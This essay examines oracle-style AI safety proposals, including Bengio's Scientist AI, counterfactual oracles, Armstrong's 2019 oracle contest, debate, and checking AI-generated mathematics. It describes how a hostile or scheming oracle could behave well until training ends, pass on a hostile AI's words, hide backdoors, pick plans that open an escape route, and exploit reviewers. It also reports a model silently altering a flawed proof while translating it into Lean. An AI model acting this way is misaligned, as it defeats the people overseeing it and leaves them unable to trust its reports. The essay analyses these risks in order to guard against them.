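If we group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

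The argument that R_shell is tiny assumes that a large disaster requires many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate the danger in 20 separate checks, and a random predictor has an independent 10% chance of making each mistake. R_shell is then 10⁻²⁰, and even if C_bad is a million, the bound is one in a hundred trillion. But mistakes can share a cause. If a single error about chemistry produces all 20, and 1% of random predictors contain that error, R_shell is 1%, and a C_bad of just 10 raises the bound to 10%. Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to harms that need coordinated or very large errors, and exclude mistakes due to poor data or too little computing power.

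The paper argues that C_bad is small because training receives no signal about consequences, but it does not measure C_bad. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities, and it specifies what the sorting of text must achieve without giving a finished method. The theorem measures safety by the best estimate that the data allow, so the guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the data. The proof suits a single oracle better than a world with many, because it covers only one predictor and leaves for later work whether several interacting predictors would stay safe.

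A dispute on LessWrong shows why C_bad matters. In working notes on oracles, one writer argued that a good enough predictor will tend to become an agent. Such a system constantly decides what to attend to and which calculations to run, and training shapes those decisions to reduce its errors. Seizing more computing power, once it could, would be the natural extension of this. A commenter replied, much as Dai had to Hubinger, that training would remove a half-formed schemer because scheming would make it less accurate. The writer answered that a schemer clever enough to recognise training would behave perfectly until it was over. The commenter granted this but pointed out that training would equally tolerate a system that behaves perfectly until release and then displays a picture of a paperclip. Anyone who expects a schemer has to explain why training would produce it rather than any of the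 other systems that score equally well.

I think this is the right demand to make of the pessimist, but it doesn't give a value for C_bad. A schemer would at least have a reason to do well in training, which the paperclip system lacks. Experiments would help, but there is little evidence so far. The one experiment in LawZero's list of research used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model read one sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers have also switched off signals in this way during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training, as the schemer in the dispute would have to.

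LawZero has not reported a test of a trained Scientist AI. In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). At the time, LawZero had about 40 staff, and its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

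### When people act on the predictions

Even a perfect predictor is useful only if someone acts on its answers, and people on LessWrong have disagreed about whether doing so brings back the dangers of an agent. One side holds that there is no safe middle ground, because an oracle is as much of an agent as any other system unless its holder ignores it. The other side replies that agents are dangerous because they choose their outputs to cause a result, and choose different ones if people try to prevent it. Leaving aside self-confirming predictions, a truthful oracle does not adjust its answers to get around people's plans. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold, it gives the same answer whatever the engineer plans to do next.

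The reply is convincing for questions of fact, but less so for requests such as "what code should I put into this robot?", an example from the same discussion. If the holder installs the code without reading it, the oracle's output controls a machine. Both sides agreed that somebody can build an agent by repeatedly asking the oracle what to do next and feeding back the results of each action. One side thought a single plan that people read before following was much less worrying than this loop. The other thought that was plausible but not certain.

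How much danger returns depends largely on how hard the holder searches for a plan. An oracle that only forecasts can still serve as the core of an agent if someone lists some actions, asks it for the consequences of each, and carries out the one with the best forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes what can go wrong if the forecasts concern what cameras will show. The action predicted to produce the most happy people may be one that makes people look happy on camera, even if the predictor is right about what the cameras will show. Suppose one plan in 10,000 achieves a perfect forecast by fooling the cameras. If the holder's staff write 20 plans, the chance that any of them does this is about 0.2%. If a program generates a million, about 100 will, and they will be at the top of the ranking.

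Bengio now wants to build an agent in much this way. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a holder of an honest predictor could ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the answers would determine what the agent does. He said that a modified form of training would give the agent the same kind of mathematical guarantee. The formal paper that followed does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor, so its theorem does not support this claim. Bengio and colleagues had also warned in 2025 that somebody could turn the Scientist AI itself into an unguarded agent by asking it how to reach a goal and feeding back the results. Technical safety would not stop a holder who wanted to do that. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* complains more broadly that the proposal "fails to think through the consequences of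 success".

### Asking what more research would find

A holder can get work out of a predictor without asking it for a plan. Hubinger and his co-authors treat a large language model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will record, where a camera is anything that puts data into the model's training set, such as a copy of the web. The user states a condition, and the model predicts what else would be observed if that condition held. For example, the user might specify that a researcher starts a project today and ask for the report the researcher would write a year later. To predict the report, the model has to predict what the researcher would do during that year.

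They regard this as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of such models, partly because prediction is a simple objective, which they expect to be easier to instil than others. They accept that a given language model may be something other than a predictor, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb or a deceptive agent.

The main restriction is that the user can specify only observations. The user can specify that a news site reports a discovery, but not that anybody made it, and the model's predictions will be based on whatever would most likely have produced the report. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of telling a model that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

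The same kind of inference can lead the predictor to attribute a text to a hostile AI. Suppose the holder asks for the text of a web page, dated ten years from now, that presents a complete solution to alignment. There might be a 2% chance that people will write such a page and a 3% chance that a hostile AI will fake one. Given that the page exists, the probability that it is a fake is 60%. Suppose the holder instead asks for a named team's half-yearly progress report. If there is a 90% chance that the team writes it and a 0.1% chance that an AI fakes it, the probability of a fake is only about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but an ambitious condition generally makes a sinister explanation more likely than a modest one does.

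The predictor can be honest and still pass on a hostile AI's words. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, who shouldn't be trusted despite being human. Their main solution is to choose conditions under which the model predicts what people would write. Before reading a report, a holder with a Scientist AI could also ask it how likely it is that a hostile AI wrote the report. The answer would be a single number, but its accuracy would be limited by the predictor's evidence about AI systems that do not exist yet.

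One contestant in Armstrong's competition argued that reading one randomly drawn prediction is about as dangerous as living through the period it covers. If there is a 6% chance that a hostile AI takes over in the next six months, there is a 6% chance that the predicted report comes from a world where it has. Asking for the most likely report could be more dangerous. People might write any of 10,000 reports, each with a probability of about 0.01%, whereas a hostile AI trying to get its report read might write the same one every time, which would make that report the most likely, at 6%. All this assumes that the predictor can work out what a more capable AI would write, which it may not be able to do.

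### The bucket chain

The same danger can arise when a forecast covers only a week. The LessWrong user cousin_it entered the competition with a plan for getting messages from the future. The holder promises that, if erasure hides the answer, staff will spend the next week watching events, then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The counterfactual oracle, which always answers as though erasure had happened, predicts that message. It might contain scientific papers or the location of a disaster.

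cousin_it then pointed out a flaw. The staff in the predicted week may go on asking the oracle questions, and most of the time they will read the answers. The message they write on day 7 can therefore repeat something from a forecast of day 14, which can repeat something from a forecast of day 21. Messages travel back through these overlapping forecasts like water along a bucket chain. If a hostile AI eventually takes control, it can write the message at the far end, and its message may reach people years before the AI exists and persuade them to build it. With a 1% chance of such a takeover each month, a forecast of one month has a 1% chance of including one. A chain stretching over ten years has a chance of about 70%.

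Armstrong's analysis of the counterfactual oracle does not rule this out, because every link in the chain can satisfy his condition that a hidden answer affects nothing. The oracle accurately predicts people whom someone else has manipulated through the other answers they read. cousin_it added that the chain is most dangerous when a plan to make AI safe depends on the oracle. The oracle predicts the world in which its answer was hidden, so the plan has lost some of the oracle's help there and a hostile AI is more likely.

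A remedy is to stop using oracles for N days after every erasure, where N is at least the length of the longest forecast. Every answer then describes a period in which nobody reads an oracle, so nothing that happens after day N can affect it. The holder has to stop only after a real erasure, but the promise protects all the answers, including the ones that people read. This works only if the holder will keep the promise. If the oracle predicts that the staff will give in on the third day, it will predict a message influenced by what they read that day.

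The pauses use up part of the lead. If the holder asks one question a day and the erasure rate is 5%, there are about 20 days of use between pauses. The pauses then take up about 26% of the lead for week-long forecasts and about 60% for month-long ones. An erasure rate of 1% reduces these shares to about 7% and 23%, but yields fewer than two scored episodes in the six months.

Asking 1,000 quick questions a day, which solved the shortage of training in the previous section, would produce about 50 erasures a day, and the resulting pause would never end. The holder can avoid this by making one random draw each day for all of that day's questions. If the longest forecast is a week, this yields about 6,700 scored answers over the six months, compared with 9,000 if there were no pauses.

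A rival with its own oracle would not pause it when the holder paused theirs. If the rival oracle's answers reached the holder's staff, even through the news, the holder's forecasts would again depend on an oracle's answers. cousin_it saw that keeping forecasts from overlapping requires worldwide coordination, and having the only oracle removes that need while the lead lasts. It also makes a hostile AI less likely during the predicted period, because no rival has a system that capable and the holder is not using its own.

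Like the slow questions discussed earlier, forecasts have to end before rivals have oracles of their own, so a one-year forecast of a researcher's work is too long even on the first day. The holder could still obtain a lot of research within that limit. On the first day, it asks for the report its team would write at the end of the six-month lead. The team reads the report and asks again the next day, so the new forecast is of a team that already knows the first report's contents. Ten such questions on ten successive days would cover about 4.8 years of the team's work, provided the oracle could predict it.

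The ten questions would also expose the team to 4.8 years of takeover risk. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a month, the chance that at least one report came from a hostile AI is about 44%. If being the sole holder cut the monthly risk to 0.05%, that chance would be about 3%. Each question also risks an erasure, after which the holder would have to stop using the oracle for the rest of the lead. If that risk is 5% per question, the chance of an erasure over the ten questions is about 40%.

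## Checking answers from a system nobody fully trusts

A report from the oracle can look the same whether it describes what a researcher would find or what a hostile AI wants people to believe. This doesn't matter for answers that people can check themselves. If a stranger claims that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anybody can multiply the two numbers, whatever the stranger's motives. A holder who asked only for answers of this kind could use an oracle whose training had gone badly wrong, provided nobody read anything except the part they could check.

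### Finding an answer and recognising one

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence. Once people know where to look, the evidence settles the question for every competent person, so nobody has to trust the genie. Each answer can be at most 1,000 characters of plain English. Aaronson's questions included where to find the missing Malaysian airliner and how to prove a famous conjecture, in an outline detailed enough for experts to complete.

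The name comes from complexity theory, where NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate, meaning a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 100?" is such a question, and 83 is a certificate. If the number has 600 digits, finding a factor may take longer than anyone can wait, but checking one still takes a single division. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, so an oracle that could find certificates would be valuable even if nobody trusted it.

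"No" answers are harder to check. When Aaronson's genie offers no evidence, people learn that none exists, because the genie is honest. A hostile oracle could withhold a certificate it has, so the holder can't infer from its silence that no certificate exists.

Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, commenting on the post, objected that people are poor verifiers. He said the plans that would solve climate change differ from the plans that sound good to humans, and he suspected that an adversarial oracle would lead to dystopia far more often than to utopia. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of a million possible plans would work, and that expert reviewers approve 90% of those and only 1% of the others. They would approve 90 good plans and about 10,000 bad ones. These reviewers are rarely wrong about any single plan, but a hostile oracle can choose whichever of the 10,000 bad plans best serves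 its goals.

### What each kind of check leaves open

The holder's ability to check an answer depends on what sort of answer it is.

| Answer | How the holder checks it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program verifies every step | Whether the theorem means what the holder wanted |
| Code with a formal specification | A program verifies a proof that the code meets the specification | Missing requirements, and faults in the machine that runs the code |
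| Design that people can test | People build it and try it | Conditions that nobody tried |
| Forecast | People wait for the outcome | Later forecasts, and whether the forecast caused the outcome |
| Plan that people can only judge | Experts read it | Whatever the experts fail to think of |

Formal proofs come closest to Aaronson's ideal. With a proof assistant, a mathematician writes the argument as code and a computer checks each step. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that this checking is a separate task from finding the argument. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and because checking a proof takes little computation.

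The weak point of a proof from the oracle is the statement it proves, which may leave out something the holder wants. Suppose the holder asks for a program that sorts lists, and the specification requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes the problem, but nobody knows how to write the corresponding requirement for "and does no harm to people". A proof also describes an idealised machine, so it can miss faults in the real one. A participant in a LessWrong discussion worried about a backdoor that combines code that is valid by itself, a subtle compiler bug and a timing fault in the chip.

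Tests examine the real machine, but only under the conditions someone tries. If a design fails at random, 300 trials without a failure let testers conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at most about 1% of the time. A hostile designer, however, could choose when it fails. If a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, testing a billion numbers a second for all six months would cover less than 0.1% of the possibilities.

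Forecasts that come true are weak evidence that the oracle is honest. Self-confirming predictions, such as the one that ruined the bank, also come true, and a dishonest oracle can forecast accurately for months so that people will believe one false forecast.

### Whether proofs alone could save the world

The strictest way to use a hostile oracle is to let it output only proofs, which no human reads. *Relevant limited AI*, a page on the reference site Arbital, where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on alignment, describes this arrangement. People choose a theorem. The oracle, in a shielded box, produces a proof and passes it to a simple verifier whose exact code is hidden from the oracle. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof.

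*Relevant limited AI* accepts that if nobody can hack the verifier, the holder gains trustworthy knowledge that the theorem is provable. But it says that nobody has yet stated a plan that would save the world given only a superhuman ability to detect which theorems are provable, and that it isn't even obvious such an oracle would be significant strategic progress. Proposing that humanity build only oracles of this kind wouldn't help either, because humanity cannot coordinate on that indefinitely.

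*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the same arrangement to every problem in NP, and then to interactive proofs, in which the verifier also asks the oracle questions. In a standard illustration, somebody tells a colour-blind person that two pens are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the pens, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the pens are identical, the other person can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be confident of a difference they cannot see, without trusting anyone. Interactive proofs can also verify some "no" answers for which nobody knows a short certificate.

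An oracle limited in this way would still give its holder a great deal of power. Drake Thomas, another of Aaronson's commenters, wondered how anybody could keep data secure if such a genie were everywhere. The holder of a one-bit verifier could ask whether some key decrypts a rival's message and begins with a 1, then ask about the next digit, and recover a 128-bit key in at most 256 questions. The holder could then read the rival's files, but that would not stop the rival's work.

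Choosing which theorem to ask about is the harder problem. Much of the difficulty in alignment is stating precisely what a safe system is, and a researcher who could write that down as a theorem would already have solved most of the problem. The holder could also ask the oracle to suggest theorems, but people would then be reading its ideas about how to build AI, which would give it all the opportunities to influence them that the verifier was supposed to remove.

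### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had to do this kind of checking on a large scale after OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, which is close to how people imagine using an oracle.

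About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a proof in Lean, a proof assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. A company representative said about half of the work was published without full verification, as reported in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the news site Retraction Watch.

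On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released the day before because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct claims. Accounts differ on who noticed the problem. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

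Since then, outside checking has gone slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve as well, which would help readers judge how far to trust a solution that nobody has checked.

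Some of the writing is too hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof. Checking them at one specialist-week each, which is optimistic for papers like that one, would occupy eight people for the whole of a six-month lead, and their expertise would need to cover most of mathematics.

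Machine checking is much faster. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its model took about 88 hours in September to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. But the machine-checked proof, written in Lean, does not match the human-readable paper. In one lemma, the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean result needs five, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

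They showed why in a small experiment that gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a true statement with a false proof. The statement was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but did not detect the error in the original proof.

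Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and people routinely translate particular texts successfully. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the Navier–Stokes result. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

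The mismatch matters more for the holder of an oracle than for the prize. A Lean certificate covers only the formal theorem. If the holder's engineers build something on an explanation, lemma or remark in the accompanying text, they are relying on text that nobody has checked.

When an answer has no Lean proof, a cautious actor has to wait for experts to check it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, decided what to do with it. In February, OpenAI had attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company ended up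 considering at least five of its attempts likely correct, while experts rejected one that it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

All of these errors could have been honest mistakes. A tired person could easily change one sign by accident, and people found that error quickly. A hostile system would put its errors where readers were least likely to look, so the rate at which experts catch honest mistakes is weak evidence of how well they would catch deliberate ones.

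### Critique and debate

A plan has no certificate to show that it is sound, but someone who cannot judge the whole plan may recognise a flaw immediately once somebody points to it. William_S shared the low-bandwidth oracle prize in Armstrong's contest for proposing that the oracle critique plans, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. In one possible version, the holder's staff write a plan in 31 numbered steps, and the oracle either names the step most likely to fail or answers "none". The oracle never writes any part of the plan. A panel then studies the named step, and the oracle earns its reward if the panel agrees that the step is faulty.

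This method works best when the oracle finds a fault. If a hostile system answers "none", that is not evidence that there are no faults. A clever critic could also point to a minor fault in step 4 to distract the panel from a serious one in step 19. The reward depends on what the panel believes after studying the step, so the method still needs a panel that can recognise a real fault.

In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending it. The judge may not have to follow the whole argument. If one debater says that a 1,024-step proof contains an error, it can name the half that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has a single step to examine. In complexity theory, a judge who could check only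 NP problems without help can settle a far larger class of questions with two perfect debaters.

The halving works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. A dishonest one may build an argument whose conclusion is clearly wrong but whose mistake neither side can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), address this by having one system break a claim into smaller claims while the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second system doesn't have to find the exact flaw. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, but only for arguments that still hold when those estimates change slightly.

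Experimental results are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used contests between AI models to estimate how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points, the estimated success rate was about 52% in debate and 10% in spotting backdoors in code. The rates fell further as the gap grew. An oracle far more capable than any person would presumably be well over 400 points ahead of its human overseers.

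The sole holder has another problem, because both debaters would have to be copies of the same oracle or something close to it. If the copies share a goal the holder does not know about, both can gain from letting the judge reach the wrong conclusion.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Another proposal, from LessWrong, limits the oracle's choice among acceptable answers. In the earlier example of the million plans, the oracle could pick the worst plan that passed review. If the holder adds a random restriction that only one or two acceptable answers satisfy, the oracle has to give one of those or nothing.

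The oracle has to choose an answer that is both good enough and allowed by a random restriction. The restriction might require, for example, that a scrambling function applied to the answer's text produce a number that the holder drew at random. Suppose a million programs would do a certain job and 100 of them contain a hidden backdoor. An oracle that selects for backdoors will always supply one of those 100 if it can choose freely. If the restriction keeps each program with a probability of one in 500,000, about two acceptable programs remain on average, and the chance that any backdoored one remains is about 0.02%.

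The calculation depends on harmful answers being rare among the acceptable ones. A critic of the proposal argued that they are common for many ambitious requests, because large projects ordinarily involve giving the oracle more access to the world. If half of all acceptable plans do this and two plans remain, the chance that at least one of them does is 75%. In the critic's example, a plan for curing cancer needs a database, and either of two respectable products would work. Choosing the one with the worse security record would be enough for the oracle to create an escape route. The proposal's defender replied that the oracle has less control when it chooses between two complete answers than when it can choose any single detail, but agreed that the method suits only goals that most acceptable answers reach without freeing the oracle.

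The oracle's ability to stay silent creates another weakness. If it refuses to answer whenever the remaining programs are clean, and the holder responds by drawing a new restriction, each draw gives it another 0.02% chance of a backdoor. After 1,000 draws, the chance is about 18%. The holder needs to set a limit on draws in advance and give up on the question when that limit is reached.

### Practising with chess advisers

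People could test how well they handle untrusted advice before anything depends on it. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose practising with chess, where machines have been superhuman for decades. Each player is randomly assigned an adviser that aims to make them either win or lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which adviser they have. A hostile adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than ignoring it.

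The paper, which Armstrong wrote with three co-authors, also suggests using chess advisers to partly test his counterfactual oracle. The plan is to train four AI players, together or in stages: the two kinds of adviser, the player they advise and an opponent. The opponent would train separately so that it does not adapt to the advisers' existence. Humans could later replace the advised player. To measure whether the advice influenced the player, the organisers could have the player choose a move first and then decide whether to switch to one that the adviser recommends.

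The games could measure how low the chance that an adviser is friendly must be before players stop listening. The authors say it would be bad news if players ignored any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, and better news if they stopped only below 20%. The games could also show whether longer messages and the freedom to ask questions help the player or the deceiver.

A hostile adviser has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good, because the player would notice an obviously terrible one. The friendly adviser's job is also difficult, because the best move often looks strange to a human and the hostile adviser can offer any reassurance that the friendly one can. Miller and colleagues therefore suspect that a friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong. A holder who acts only on advice they understand would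 similarly lose the answers that go furthest beyond human understanding.

A player should sometimes follow an adviser who is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of 100 doors, and there is a 10% chance that the adviser is friendly and knows which. Following the advice wins 10% of the time, while guessing wins 1%. A chess player in a hopeless position has the same reason to follow advice. The experiment would exclude such positions, but a holder who expected a rival to end the world anyway might feel that they were in one. Unlike the chess player, though, the holder could end up with something worse than a loss by following bad advice.

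In 2023, LessWrong members organised chess games on a similar principle, with strong human players as the advisers, some honest and some lying. Such games can test how people respond to conflicting advice, but the gap in ability is much smaller than the one discussed in the 2020 paper. Chess advice is also unusually easy to check, because each game ends within hours and a strong engine can then identify the bad moves. The holder of an oracle would have no comparable tool for checking a plan.

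### The claim that no answer worth having is checkable

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that these methods cannot solve the holder's problem. He claimed that a general AI has no output that humans can check and then safely use to save the world. An answer's consequences unfold in a world too large and poorly understood for people to trace them, and a system that is better than its checkers in the relevant field will consider possibilities that they cannot. On this view, an answer simple enough to check will be too weak to stop other people from building dangerous AI.

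Paul Christiano replied the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued from practical experience in research and development that verifying something is much easier than producing it in almost every field. For example, an engineer can test a battery they could not have invented, and a referee can follow a proof that took years to find.

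Aaronson's later experience supports Christiano on this point. In 2025, Aaronson consulted GPT-5 on a problem that he thought would take him and a colleague a week or two (Willison, 2025). After five minutes, it gave him a confident and plausible answer that he could tell was wrong. He explained why, and a few rounds later he had something useful. The Navier–Stokes result also supports Christiano, since 17 hours of formal work gave good reason to believe a theorem that had been open for decades.

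However, Christiano's generalisation is based on evidence from research fields, where colleagues rarely try to deceive each other. Aaronson's rounds of correction would be dangerous with a hostile system. Each time he rejects an answer, he reveals an error he can see, and the exchange stops at the first answer in which he sees none. That answer is usually correct if the system is honest, but a hostile system could use the exchange to learn which errors he misses.

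Yudkowsky's claim is also stronger than his evidence. He says that no suitable answer exists, but the Arbital page says only that nobody has stated a plan that would work with proofs alone. A single example would refute him, and the holder could use the oracle to help look for one. But the holder would then need a way to check the oracle's proposal as well as the answer that followed.

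## Asking the oracle for alignment research

The most popular suggestion for using an oracle is to ask it for alignment research. The holder would use the six-month lead for this research, then either build a safe and more powerful system or publish the method for everyone to use. An advantage of research over a finished plan for saving the world is that it comes in pieces, such as proofs, experiments and criticisms, and people can test some of them before relying on any.

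A user can't simply ask one of Armstrong's oracles to solve alignment, because each question needs a way to score the answer. In 2019 he held a contest to collect useful questions whose answers can be scored.

### The contest

*Contest* was open until 31 August 2019. Armstrong offered $350 for the best question for a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. People entered by posting a comment, as often as they liked. After seeing some early entries, he added that each entry had to state how long an episode would last and how the holder would calculate the outcome. The oracle could run only once per episode, and anyone who proposed using several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would work.

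Armstrong (2019) reminded readers of the contest deadline in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*. Wei Dai replied that future contests should reserve some of the money for comments that point out flaws. Armstrong partly did this when he announced the winners in June 2020, giving $200 of the last $300 to people who had found problems.

| Prize | Winner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
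| $350 (counterfactual) | Wei Dai | Predicting the results of human work |
| $350 (low-bandwidth, shared) | Wei Dai and William_S | Finding evidence of serious crimes; criticising plans |
| $150 | cousin_it | Finding the "bucket chain" flaw |
| $50 | evhub | Using oracles for iterated amplification |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | Criticising evhub's idea |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
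| $25 | romeostevensit | Listing issues around oracles |

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong explained that the best questions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. The holder gets the result without waiting for people to do the work.

### Predicting what people would produce

Dai's simplest entry has the oracle predict posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish work on alignment. The holder specifies a future period and a number of posts, and the oracle returns the text of the best posts it predicts for that period. If erasure hides the text, the forum carries on as usual, and at the end of the period a program rewards the oracle according to how closely its posts resemble those with the most reader votes. If the text is not erased, researchers read the predicted posts immediately.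 For a forum with 50 full-time researchers and a period of one month, a good answer would save about four years of one person's work.

The comparison between texts is a weak point. Dai suggested using a machine-learning model to judge similarity, but warned that the oracle might find text that exploits a fault in the model. In that case, he would use a simpler measure. A program that counted shared words would be harder to exploit, but it would give the right idea a low score if it was worded differently.

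Somebody asked Dai what would happen if another AI wrote some of the future posts to manipulate people. He suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety team instead. Another entrant proposed sampling 100 predicted messages and releasing only a summary that no single message could affect much. If hostile systems wrote ten of the messages, and each could change the probability of any particular summary by at most 1%, together they could change it by only about 10%. Dai doubted this would work for any of his own entries, since a summary so insensitive to individual messages could hardly contain a research paper.

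He also entered a more ambitious idea under the title "Superintelligent Agents". The holder asks the oracle what a committee would recommend doing next, and a machine carries out the recommendation without anyone reading it first. The recommendation may be to ask the oracle another question. For example, the committee might want forecasts of several experiments' results, then a prediction of what it would recommend after seeing those forecasts. If erasure hides a recommendation, the real committee meets, reads the earlier results and decides, and a program compares its decision with the stored answer. If erasure hides a forecast, the holder runs the experiment and the committee describes or grades what happened.

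If the committee took an hour over each decision, 1,000 decisions would take about half a working year. The oracle might predict them all in minutes. But even if each prediction had a 99.9% chance of being right, there would be only about a 37% chance that all 1,000 were right. The arrangement also falls outside the six-month question, because the answers affect the world without passing through a person. Dai acknowledges this in his title. He compared the entry with cousin_it's plan for getting messages from the future and said the only difference was the human between the oracle and the action.

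### Building answers from smaller answers

A prediction of human work is normally no better than the work itself. Evan Hubinger, who entered as evhub, hoped to get past this limit with iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with a machine's help on parts of it, and the machine learns to produce the improved answer alone. The machine then helps with harder questions.

In Hubinger's version, the holder asks a question Q and the oracle's answer M(Q) goes into a sealed store. If erasure happens, a person answers Q and may consult the oracle about any other question. Each of these subquestions has its own chance of erasure, in which case a person has to answer it in the same way. An automatic measure of distance, d, then compares the person's answer with the stored one. The oracle's penalty is

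L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

where H(Q | M) is what the person writes with the oracle's help.

Suppose each question splits into three, for five levels below the original. The full tree has 364 questions, so one person spending a day on each would need about a year and a half of working days. If the oracle has already learned to answer the lower-level questions, that person can score its answer to the original question in one day.

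Dai worried that the oracle might answer the subquestions in a way that made the person's final answer predictable rather than correct. Another reader described how this could happen. The oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the person should give this same argument as their own answer. The person then copies it, so the distance is zero and the oracle gets a perfect score at every level.

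Christiano wasn't sure there was a special problem here. He argued that if the oracle cares only about the question it is answering, it gains nothing by making a different question easier. If it also cares about later questions, it is not myopic, and asking questions one after another would be unsafe too. He also objected that entrants reasoned about which behaviour would earn reward, when they should have reasoned about which system would result from training.

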